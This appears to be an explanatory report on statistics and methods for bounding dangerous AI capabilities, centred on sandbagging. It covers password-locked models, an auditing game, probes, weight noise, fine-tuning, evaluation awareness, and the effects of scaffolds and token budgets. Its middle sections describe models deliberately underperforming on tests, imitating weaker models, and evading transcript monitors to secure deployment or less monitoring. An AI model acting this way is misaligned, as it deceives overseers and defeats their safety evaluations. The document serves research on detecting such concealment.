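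At some point the required test becomes too large to run. If 100,000 independent prompts is the practical maximum, a clean result cannot halve the odds for a harm that occurs less than about once in 72,000 prompts. Kaur recommends that evaluators stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other evidence. Graders can sometimes avoid the problem by also counting borderline outputs, which are more common. The resulting limit then applies to borderline outputs, and they still have to argue that it is informative about the serious ones.

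Kaur also finds that, at an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. Both runs favour the acceptable hypothesis, the second less strongly. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three. The result therefore does not mean that a clean run can outweigh a demonstration of danger.

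The comparison changes if the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, which is usually what a developer wants to know when bounding capability. One reproduced success is then almost conclusive evidence that it can, apart from the chance of a false positive. A test with no successes barely changes the odds if even a capable model would succeed so rarely under those prompts that the test would probably miss it.

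The paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary, and anyone can check the formula with a calculator. The inputs are less reliable, because few developers publish harm rates for their newest models and Kaur had to assume values.

### Why a high success rate is not enough

A red team that adapts its approach to each reply can learn more from one campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts. To cover such procedures, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two properties of the test. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure succeeds on a model that has the dangerous property, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds on a model that does not. When *n* independent runs all fail, the likelihood ratio is

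Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

For a capability test, *q*₁ is the test sensitivity. A test that never flags an incapable model has a *q*₀ of zero.

Kaur illustrates the formula with invented values. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. A fixed set of prompts used to compare rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of both groups, a failure provides no evidence, even though its success rate on capable models is just as high. If it succeeds against 90% of capable models and 85% of incapable ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

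Making a test easier can make it worse at distinguishing capable models from incapable ones. Testers might give hints so detailed that nearly any model could finish the task, or use a grader that accepts vague answers. Both changes raise success rates, including those of incapable models. Better elicitation has to raise *q*₁ without raising *q*₀ by a similar amount.

Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build the reference models needed to estimate *q*₁ but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The other rate, *q*₀, is harder to estimate because evaluators need a model they can be confident lacks the capability. If they can only put an upper bound on *q*₀, they can still use it to calculate the minimum strength of the evidence a failure provides. The ratio they need depends on the prior odds and how bad each kind of mistake would be, as does the decision threshold for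 treating a model as capable.

### When many tests amount to a few

All of these formulas use the number of independent trials, which testers can easily overcount. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial. To run a second, the team has to start again with a different operator or a fresh random seed and carry nothing over.

Testers also tend to write fixed prompts in families, producing many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends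 modeling the dependence statistically to set formal limits.

Developers do not always publish enough data to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful cases by prompt. A 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

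The correction for families does not account for a mistake that affects every test. Suppose a capable model would succeed in 1% of attempts, an incapable one would never succeed, and 458 attempts all fail. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood ratio is 0.99⁴⁵⁸, or about 0.01. But if there is a 10% chance that a defect in the team's scaffold prevents even a capable model from succeeding, the ratio becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, and no number of further attempts can bring it below 0.1.

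The same limit applies to any blind spot that affects all of a team's work, such as a shared belief about how an attack would proceed. Adding a second team whose scaffold had an independent 10% chance of a defect would lower the limit to 1%, but two teams that learned from the same papers may share most of their blind spots.

Dependence between attempts also affects predictions about real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden factor determines the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. Suppose the model always succeeds for the one user in a hundred who has the right tool and never for anyone else. The average success rate on a first attempt is 1%. If attempts were independent, a random user would have a 0.01% chance of completing a two-step task in two attempts, but the actual chance is 1%. The hidden factor can also lower the risk. A random user who makes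 100 attempts at one step has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% if attempts were independent.

Finally, the test prompts may differ from what people type after release. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By Kaur's measures, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Regardless of this measurement, if a kind of request is very rare in the test and common in use, a test that finds no failures cannot establish a limit on failures in use. Evaluators need a separate argument that connects test results to behavior in use.

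### Estimating what has not appeared yet

When testing turns up nothing, testers have only the number of trials to work with. If a model has produced many different results, they can use how often those results repeat to estimate how much they have yet to see. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers needed to estimate the probabilities of rare items.

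*Good–Turing estimation* uses the number of items that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a tester asks a model to name a chess opening 1,000 times, and it names 150 different openings, 30 of them only once. The chance that its next answer will be a new opening is about 30/1,000, or 3%. If no opening had appeared only once, the tester would have reason to think the list was nearly complete.

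*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the identity behind this estimate. The chance of seeing an item with probability *p* exactly once in *n* + 1 draws is (*n* + 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing by *n* + 1 leaves *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that *n* draws miss the item and the next draw produces it. The sum over all items is the chance that the next draw is new. So, on average, the share of draws that produced one-time items equals the chance of a new item, apart from the small difference between *n* and *n* + 1.

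This is a probability and not a number of items. The 3% might consist of 30 unseen openings with a 0.1% chance each, or of 3,000 with a 0.001% chance each. Estimating the number requires further extrapolation. Let *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ be the numbers of items seen once, twice and three times. In a further sample *t* times as large as the original, the classical estimate of the number of new items is

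*t* × *n*₁ − *t*² × *n*₂ + *t*³ × *n*₃ − …

The estimate is unstable when *t* is large. At *t* = 100, one more item seen twice would change it by 10,000. Statisticians therefore use a *smoothed* version that gives much less weight to the terms that cause this instability.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed version to nine language models. In one experiment they asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each one appeared. From these counts they estimated how many theorems each model would name if they made 100 times as many requests. They did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each.

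In experiments by Li and colleagues, the older ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189). Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases out of an estimated 7,564. Across all the experiments, which also covered document searches and open-ended questions, they concluded that models typically expressed only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge.

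The researchers checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many requests. Some of these totals contradict each other. Mistral 7B is estimated to know 1,723 anatomical diseases but only 1,276 human diseases of every kind, although the first group is part of the second. The results are good evidence that more sampling would reveal more items, but they don't justify using the totals as firm upper bounds.

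The estimates also depend on how testers prompt the model. When Li and colleagues wrote clearer instructions and asked for more theorems at a time, both the observed and the estimated totals rose. The method therefore estimates what a model would produce if testers kept prompting it in the same way, not what it would produce with a better prompt.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use Good–Turing estimation where successes are common and easy to sort by method. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network 400 times, and 12 of its routes appear only once. The chance that the next break-in will use a new route is then about 3% (12/400), which is a reason to keep testing. If every route had appeared more than once, more runs of the same test would probably reveal few new ones.

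But the estimate covers only routes that the test allows and the testers can recognise. If the practice network has no human staff, the model cannot get in by deceiving an employee, and counting the other routes will not show whether it could do so on a network with staff. Similarly, testers cannot use a list of theorems to estimate how many diseases a model knows. Li and colleagues point out that their method requires countable items that a grader can verify. They did not extend it to proof techniques, because software cannot easily identify which techniques a proof uses. Good–Turing estimation can therefore help with untested items of a known kind, but not with unknown kinds of capability, because testers have no sample of these to count and no grader to sort them.

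### Why behaviour alone cannot certify absence

All of these calculations assume that a model that fails a task cannot do it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran works out what tests can certify when the model may be underperforming on purpose. He starts from the premise that an agent can ignore a distinction it perceives, as a chess player can lose on purpose, but cannot respond to one it doesn't perceive.

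One of his examples uses worked solutions to a problem. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which gives 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final digit. It sends each solution to a model and accepts in reply any solution with the same final digit.

Consider three models. The expert reads both the reasoning and the digit. The novice and the third model read only the digit, and the third model mistakes every 8 for a 3. To hide its skill, the expert always replies with a valid solution that has the right digit. The novice does the same because it cannot do anything else. Both pass all 20 tests with identical replies, so the judge cannot tell that one of them can recognise flawed reasoning. The third model gives the same reply to a 3 as to an 8, so it fails at least one of those tests. If the judge treated failure as a sign of concealment,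 it would wrongly suspect the third model, which is hiding nothing, and overlook the expert.

With a judge that also reads the reasoning, an expert that cooperates would pass all 20 tests, and the judge would learn that the expert recognises flawed reasoning. An expert that hid this skill would still fail on all ten flawed solutions, as the novice would. This judge can therefore confirm a skill that the model shows, but it still cannot tell a hidden skill from a missing one.

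Mahran proves a general version of this. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can work out which inputs look alike to the evaluator. It can then behave like any weaker model that relies only on those distinctions. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator can detect it from behaviour, however many questions the evaluator asks. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model cooperates.

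The proof assumes that a model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, so the model keeps no memory between questions. Any random seed counts as part of the input. To be sure of exposing a model that misses a distinction, the evaluator must test every relevant pair of inputs. If such a model answers at random, it passes both halves of a pair with probability at most 1/4, or at most 1/4ᵐ if the evaluator tests each half *m* times.

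Mahran also assumes that perception is exact, although real models may tell two inputs apart only some of the time. His result applies only to the behaviour of a model whose weights stay fixed, so it does not cover fine-tuning. It also does not rule out limits that researchers prove from a model's architecture.

A program can distinguish inputs perfectly and still be unable to solve any problem. One that copies its input, for example, can return a different output for every input. Most language models can copy text, so they easily meet Mahran's main condition, even though many have no dangerous ability to hide. To hide an ability in practice, a model must be able to compute a convincing imitation of a weaker one. The proof shows that a suitable set of replies exists, but it does not establish whether a given model could find them. The model would also have to know which mistakes a weaker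 model makes. If it guessed wrong, a careful evaluator might notice. However, odd mistakes are evidence of concealment only to an evaluator who already knows how an honest weak model behaves.

Mahran's paper, like Kaur's, is a single-author preprint from 2026. Successful hiding caps a test's sensitivity, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below the chance that a capable model would imitate an incapable one perfectly throughout the test. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about models that recognise a test and settle on one strategy for all of it, since every result then depends on the same choice. Neither paper gives a figure for that chance, so researchers have to estimate it in other ways, for example by training models to underperform and measuring how often testers catch them.

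## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

Researchers can find out how often testers miss a hidden ability by hiding one themselves. They take a model that can do a task, train it to do the task badly, and see whether testers can restore its performance. Because the researchers have measured the ability they hid, they know what the testers should find. Outside such an experiment, sandbagging is hard to establish because the model's real capability may be unknown, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out.

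The usual design is a *password-locked model*, which performs well only when its prompt contains a secret password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it is what an ordinary tester would see. Testers who do not have the password then try to raise the lower score. Their recovery rate is

(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

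If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises the score to 50% without the password recovers three-quarters of the hidden performance. Researchers can estimate the test's sensitivity by repeating this measurement on many models.

The experiments carry little risk because researchers can hide harmless skills. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses test questions that contain no hazardous knowledge, and its training only weakens models that are already public.

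### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained open models with about seven billion parameters to answer like a weaker model unless the password was present. The hidden skills were writing programs, solving mathematical problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

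Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked best. On the three tasks that call for a longer answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. The models recovered fully on every task except explaining mistakes in code, where they improved quickly but never reached the level they showed with the password. This was probably because the researchers had built up that skill with reinforcement learning, and imitating written examples could not match it.

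When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on several subjects, demonstrations from one usually restored performance on the others too, even if each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject they had not locked helped much less.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own level with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a real assessment from 2024, in which Anthropic tried to bring out Claude 3's weapons-related and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators who train a new model to copy an old one may get a score closer to the old model's ability than to the new one's.

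Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models imitated a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective in that comparison.

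### A blind test of the evaluators

The researchers in these studies knew which models had a hidden ability. Real evaluators do not, so they can miss a hidden ability or wrongly suspect a model that is doing its best. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for both mistakes. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science, computer security exercises and tic-tac-toe.

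Two of the five models, both built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, were sandbaggers. The model code-named Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on the security exercises. The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd but harmless habits.

The teams first held a practice round with five simpler models. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and flagged none of the benign models. It did much worse in the final game, where it had classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours without permission to train them. It judged each benign model more than 90% likely to be a sandbagger and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

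The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. Its estimated probability that Cedar was hiding capabilities rose from 25% to 96%, and it dropped its accusation against one benign model. But it kept accusing the other two benign models and lowered its probability for Oak from 93% to 49%, so it classified two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to fine-tune on the security exercises, the only test on which Oak was hiding capabilities.

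The blue team's expectations led it to misjudge Yew, one of the benign models. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model the team had received as a trusted baseline, with extra layers that did nothing. The team thought Yew was a much larger model and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones.

The first phase provided no useful evidence by the measure Kaur proposed, which compares how often a test flags sandbagging models with how often it flags benign ones. The team flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three benign models. Five models are too few to estimate either rate well. The stated probabilities are also unreliable, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win, which probably encouraged exaggeration.

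### Prompting, probes, noise and fine-tuning compared

After the game, the two teams worked together on methods that the blue team had not tried or had not had time to finish. The table combines the results of this joint work with those of the game.

| Method | Where models hid performance | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | Frequent false alarms |
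| Prompting | Oak gained 8 points on the security exercises; Cedar gained less than some benign models | Comparable or larger gains in some benign models |
| Probes for deception | Clear signal in Cedar on many tests, none that was usable in Oak | False alarms |
| Noise in the weights | Best score about 9% above the starting score on average | About 4% above |
| Fine-tuning on one demonstration from the same test | Full recovery in Cedar and Oak | Gains of about 10 points in some cases, more on tic-tac-toe |
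| Fine-tuning on a different test | Large gains in Cedar, almost none in Oak | Gains of up to about 10 points |
| Training against refusals | No gains | No gains |

Prompting misled the blue team most. Its members expected changes to the instructions to raise a sandbagger's scores more than a benign model's, but even irrelevant text, such as Bible verses, raised some benign models' scores. Different models responded to different prompts, so comparing them with the trusted model did not help.

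A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave higher readings for Cedar than for the trusted model on many tests, and later analysis showed that Cedar's readings fell when it received its password. The blue team would have done somewhat better by relying on the probes, but it had no good way to check that they measured deception, and in some benign models they reacted to harmless habits. A later overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that such probes vary from model to model and struggle to generalise across types of deception.

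Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it perform worse. If the model is deliberately underperforming, however, the noise may disrupt that behavior while leaving much of its ability intact, so its score rises. Tice and colleagues proposed this as a test in 2024, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists it among five approaches to detection. Taylor and colleagues found that noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been told to underperform. For models trained to underperform, the average gain was only about 9%, compared with 4% on tasks where the models were performing well. The test's effectiveness therefore depends on the cause of the underperformance, which nobody would know in a real model. The test also requires many repeated runs, which take a lot of compute for long tasks.

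Fine-tuning on a single demonstration was the only method that fully restored both sandbaggers' performance. It was less reliable for identifying them, because benign models sometimes improved too. An evaluator who wants an upper bound can accept this, because the bound has to include any capability that earlier testing missed, whether the cause was sandbagging or weak elicitation. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging by training on the test task itself.

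The size of a gain is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak improved by about 35 points on the security exercises after training on one demonstration, although its password raised its score by only 13. That is a recovery rate of about 270%, so the training must have done more than recover the hidden capability. The higher score is still a better basis for an upper bound if attackers could train the model in the same way.

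These results do not yet give evaluators a usable estimate of sensitivity. A method that revealed hidden abilities in only 22% of sandbagging models would still succeed on two out of two about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so two successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 22%. To support the 91% sensitivity required in the earlier worked example, researchers would need about 32 successes in a row, on models that differ enough to count as independent. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team cannot provide statistical guarantees.

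### When fine-tuning should expose a hidden ability

Redwood Research's explanation for why one example can restore a skill is that the model already has the skill, so training only has to stop it from underperforming, which is a simple change. Developers have similarly found that a few training examples can remove refusals. Redwood's explanation applies only if the training tasks trigger the underperformance and the training signal penalises it.

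Cedar and Oak illustrate the first of these conditions. Cedar held back on almost every task, so training it on one science question also raised its score on the security exercises by 17 points. Oak held back only on the security exercises. Training it on a reasoning puzzle raised its reasoning score by 7 points but left its security score unchanged. Testers who left security out of the training would therefore have missed the one ability Oak was hiding.

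Evaluators can avoid this by training on the dangerous task itself, but then the model may learn a skill it did not have, and its score may overstate what it would do as released. According to Redwood Research, the less the training tasks resemble the test tasks, the less the model can learn from them about the test, but the greater the risk that it holds back only on the test.

A model might also perform well when it recognises that it is in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues consider this an open problem for training-based elicitation because their own models did not have this strategy.

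Training penalises underperformance only if someone can supply or recognise a better answer. In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from a Claude model stronger than the ones under test. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so human experts have to write the answers. If their answers are worse than the model could give, training may not bring out its full capability, as happened with the demonstrations from Llama 7B. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a reference answer.

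Redwood Research points out that human demonstrators and graders can spend a week checking or improving something that a model produced in five minutes. Training may therefore keep working until models are far better than people. The exceptions are tasks that suit models unusually well, such as recognising an anonymous author by their style. A model that was worse than people at most things could still be better at these, and its testers might not notice that it was holding back.

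Even a good signal can miss rare underperformance. Suppose a model deliberately fails one training task in 200. Correcting this would raise its average score by only half a percentage point, so training does little to discourage it. Such rare failures are a minor concern for a developer who cares about average performance, but a serious one if succeeding even once at the failed task would be dangerous.

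Some abilities may have no usable training signal. For example, a model that has practised picking up new skills over a few days of work might become able to do so over a month, without any training on month-long tasks. Training it on tasks that long might not be practical, and fine-tuning it on short tasks would give evaluators little assurance about the longer ones.

Recent work suggests that imperfect supervision is less of an obstacle to recovering hidden capabilities than it seemed. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models that researchers had trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The supervisors could not reliably check the answers, yet fine-tuning on demonstrations combined with reinforcement learning reliably restored the models' performance. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop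 AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, and that the result holds only while the model cannot distinguish training from deployment. The method can therefore work with weaker graders, but only if the training tasks trigger the underperformance.

Reinforcement learning is also less dependable by itself. Jang and colleagues trained models that resisted it, although fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly recovered the capabilities those models had suppressed.

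### From planted concealment to real models

Every model in these experiments underperformed because somebody had trained it to. The results apply to other models only if the same methods work on underperformance that arises without such training, and there are several reasons to think that deliberately trained underperformance is easier to undo.

A password-locked model can follow the simple rule of performing badly unless the password is present. A model that underperformed strategically might do so in ways that depend on the situation and are harder to train away. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of the hidden skills further just before locking them, which probably made those skills easier to recover. And because they had taught the locked models to attempt each task, reinforcement learning usually had something to reward, whereas a model outside the experiment might never make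 a serious attempt.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested one of these concerns directly. Fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially, so a lock added at the end of training might be easier to remove than one present from the start. They trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits, adding the lock to some from the start and to others later. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent, but the number was still small. This result eases the concern about when the lock is added, but it is weaker evidence about the other differences, since a network that manipulates digits has no reasons of its own for failing.

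In other ways, the auditing game may have made sandbagging harder to detect than it would be in practice. The red team, playing a malicious developer, built its models to defeat the blue team. It trained its sandbaggers when to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it. A model that decided for itself might have to reason in writing, where a monitor could read it. In the practice round, a sandbagger that had learned from instructions to underperform sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the blue team did better.

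The training method can also affect what testers conclude about a detection technique. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have built to show a particular fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared ways of producing models with demographic biases in clinical reasoning. One common training method left the models closer to the original than another did, and the choice of method affected the conclusions that researchers could draw about the models' internals. A probe that detects a model trained to sandbag might therefore be reacting to side effects of that training. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism shows the intended fault, keeps its general abilities and still produces natural output.

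Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would remove much of the doubt about fine-tuning. If fine-tuning works because it only has to remove a decision to hold back, it should work on many kinds of underperformance, and success on several kinds would support that theory. This is a reasonable argument for varying the models, tasks and training methods, but the variety so far is limited. The two sandbagging models in the final auditing game shared a base model, and most experiments use questions with clear correct answers.

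Even more varied experiments could measure recovery only up to a level that researchers have already seen the model reach. Researchers can hide a known programming skill and test whether they can recover it, but they cannot do this with an ability that no one has observed. Password-locked models also cover only abilities that some prompt could bring out, so experiments on them do not show what new tools or extensive further training would add.

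For now, these experiments are better for ranking methods than for measuring how often each one detects hidden capabilities. Prompting and transcript reading failed on models whose abilities the red team knew, so a developer should not rely on them alone to rule out sandbagging. Fine-tuning on the test task has worked best, but a developer would have to assume that it detects hidden capabilities less often in a real model than in the planted cases.

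### Whether current models recognise tests

How much evaluators should allow for sandbagging also depends on whether models can recognise a test and tend to hold back when they do. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that leading models can distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some models reason about how to respond strategically.

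Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats the problem as unresolved. Kumari's September 2026 news article, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic considers it possible that they do so more consistently than researchers believe, because its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It also raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model temporarily lowers its performance on a dangerous-capability test, either on human instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

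The company has tried to make its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and running them on realistic infrastructure. Kumari reports that the company also intends to keep arguments that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring deployed models. Monitoring can catch a model using an ability it had hidden, but only after the developer has decided to deploy the model.

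*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary, quotes Anthropic's description of a "lightweight" check in which a model graded a random sample of 1,000 of the company's dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic reasoned that a model might not always mention an intention to sandbag in its written reasoning but would probably mention it sometimes. The commentary doubts that this will remain true as models improve.

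If a grader found no sandbagging in a sample of 1,000 transcripts, the rule of three would put its rate at no more than about 0.3%, but only for sandbagging the grader could recognise. In the auditing game, a team of people and automated tools found nothing suspicious in one model's transcripts. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* summarises another experiment, in which leading models underperformed without alerting a monitor of their written reasoning 16–36% of the time. Reading transcripts is an easy way to catch a model that sandbags clumsily. To find out what a more careful model can do, a developer would have to fine-tune it on good answers to the same tests and measure it again.

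## Testing the same model again with more effort

With an ordinary model, nobody knows what score the testers should have found. But a second team can test the same weights with more effort and see whether the score rises. If the first team measured *M*₁ and the second measured *M*₂, the elicitation gap in the first test was at least *M*₂ − *M*₁. It may have been larger, because a third team might get an even higher score.

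### Better scaffolds

Some of the largest gains came when testers let a model do something that an earlier test had prevented. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues sharply raised models' scores on reasoning problems just by telling them to think step by step. In the original CyberSecEval 2 test (2024), by contrast, a model received a program's source code and could give only a single answer, with no accompanying reasoning.

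Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, produced the jump from 5% to 71% and then 100% that Barnett and Thiergart cite. Their scaffold, Naptime, let GPT-4 Turbo reason at length, use programming tools and correct near misses, and it checked each answer automatically. Their results also separate the effect of the scaffold from that of repetition. With the original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2% on one attempt and 20% on the best of twenty, all of it partial credit. Glazunov and Brand expected that score to level off at around 50% with more attempts. With the scaffold, the model scored 71% on a single attempt.

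The same scaffold helped much less in other cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's one-attempt score rose only from 1% to 4%. On a second set of tests, covering other memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's one-attempt score rose from 26% to 32%. For that comparison, the team had removed an unintended easy solution and given both setups the same crash detector. With Naptime and twenty attempts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the buffer overflows, then 72% after the team added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a flaw. Glazunov and Brand expected the sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo too, so that model's small gain may have been a failure of elicitation.

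Scaffolds still make a large difference to current models' scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores models on how efficiently they play compared with humans. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

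OpenAI had an interest in showing that the benchmark underrated its model, but the organisation that runs the benchmark later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, though at different reasoning settings. At the "max" setting, switching from the standard scaffold to the other raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% and cut the cost from $26,098 to $17,332. At the "low" setting, the same switch raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. The gap for the same weights was therefore about 36 points at one setting and 80 at the other.

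ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both results. The result from the standard scaffold compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do need the second result, which is still only a lower bound.

### More attempts and larger budgets

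A score can also change when evaluators count attempts differently. According to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. The commentary favors the second method because real users can often try again or choose the best of several outputs. This reasoning assumes users can tell which output is best. Anthropic once justified allowing ten attempts differently, arguing that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds one time in ten until it succeeds much more often.

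Repeating a test sometimes adds little. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across the two runs, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how models perform when they can work for longer. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, describes security exercises with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.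 Stopping at 10 million tokens would have saved a little money per run, and more over many tasks and repeats, but testers would have missed these successes.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a change in *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on security tasks, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

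AISI knew that the 2.5-million-token limit made models look weaker. It kept the limit for tracking progress because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The low limit makes models easier to compare, but the resulting horizon is a poor estimate of the most they can do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether larger token budgets also help outside cybersecurity. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and when a model's history grew long, a summary replaced the older part. Compared with typical budgets in published tests, the largest budgets added an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 11.7 points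 on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. They added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, which both test software engineering.

Part of this difference comes from the starting token budgets. Published tests typically allow 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam but up to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where the larger budget was less than double that. When AISI started its comparison at 1 million tokens instead, it reported an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

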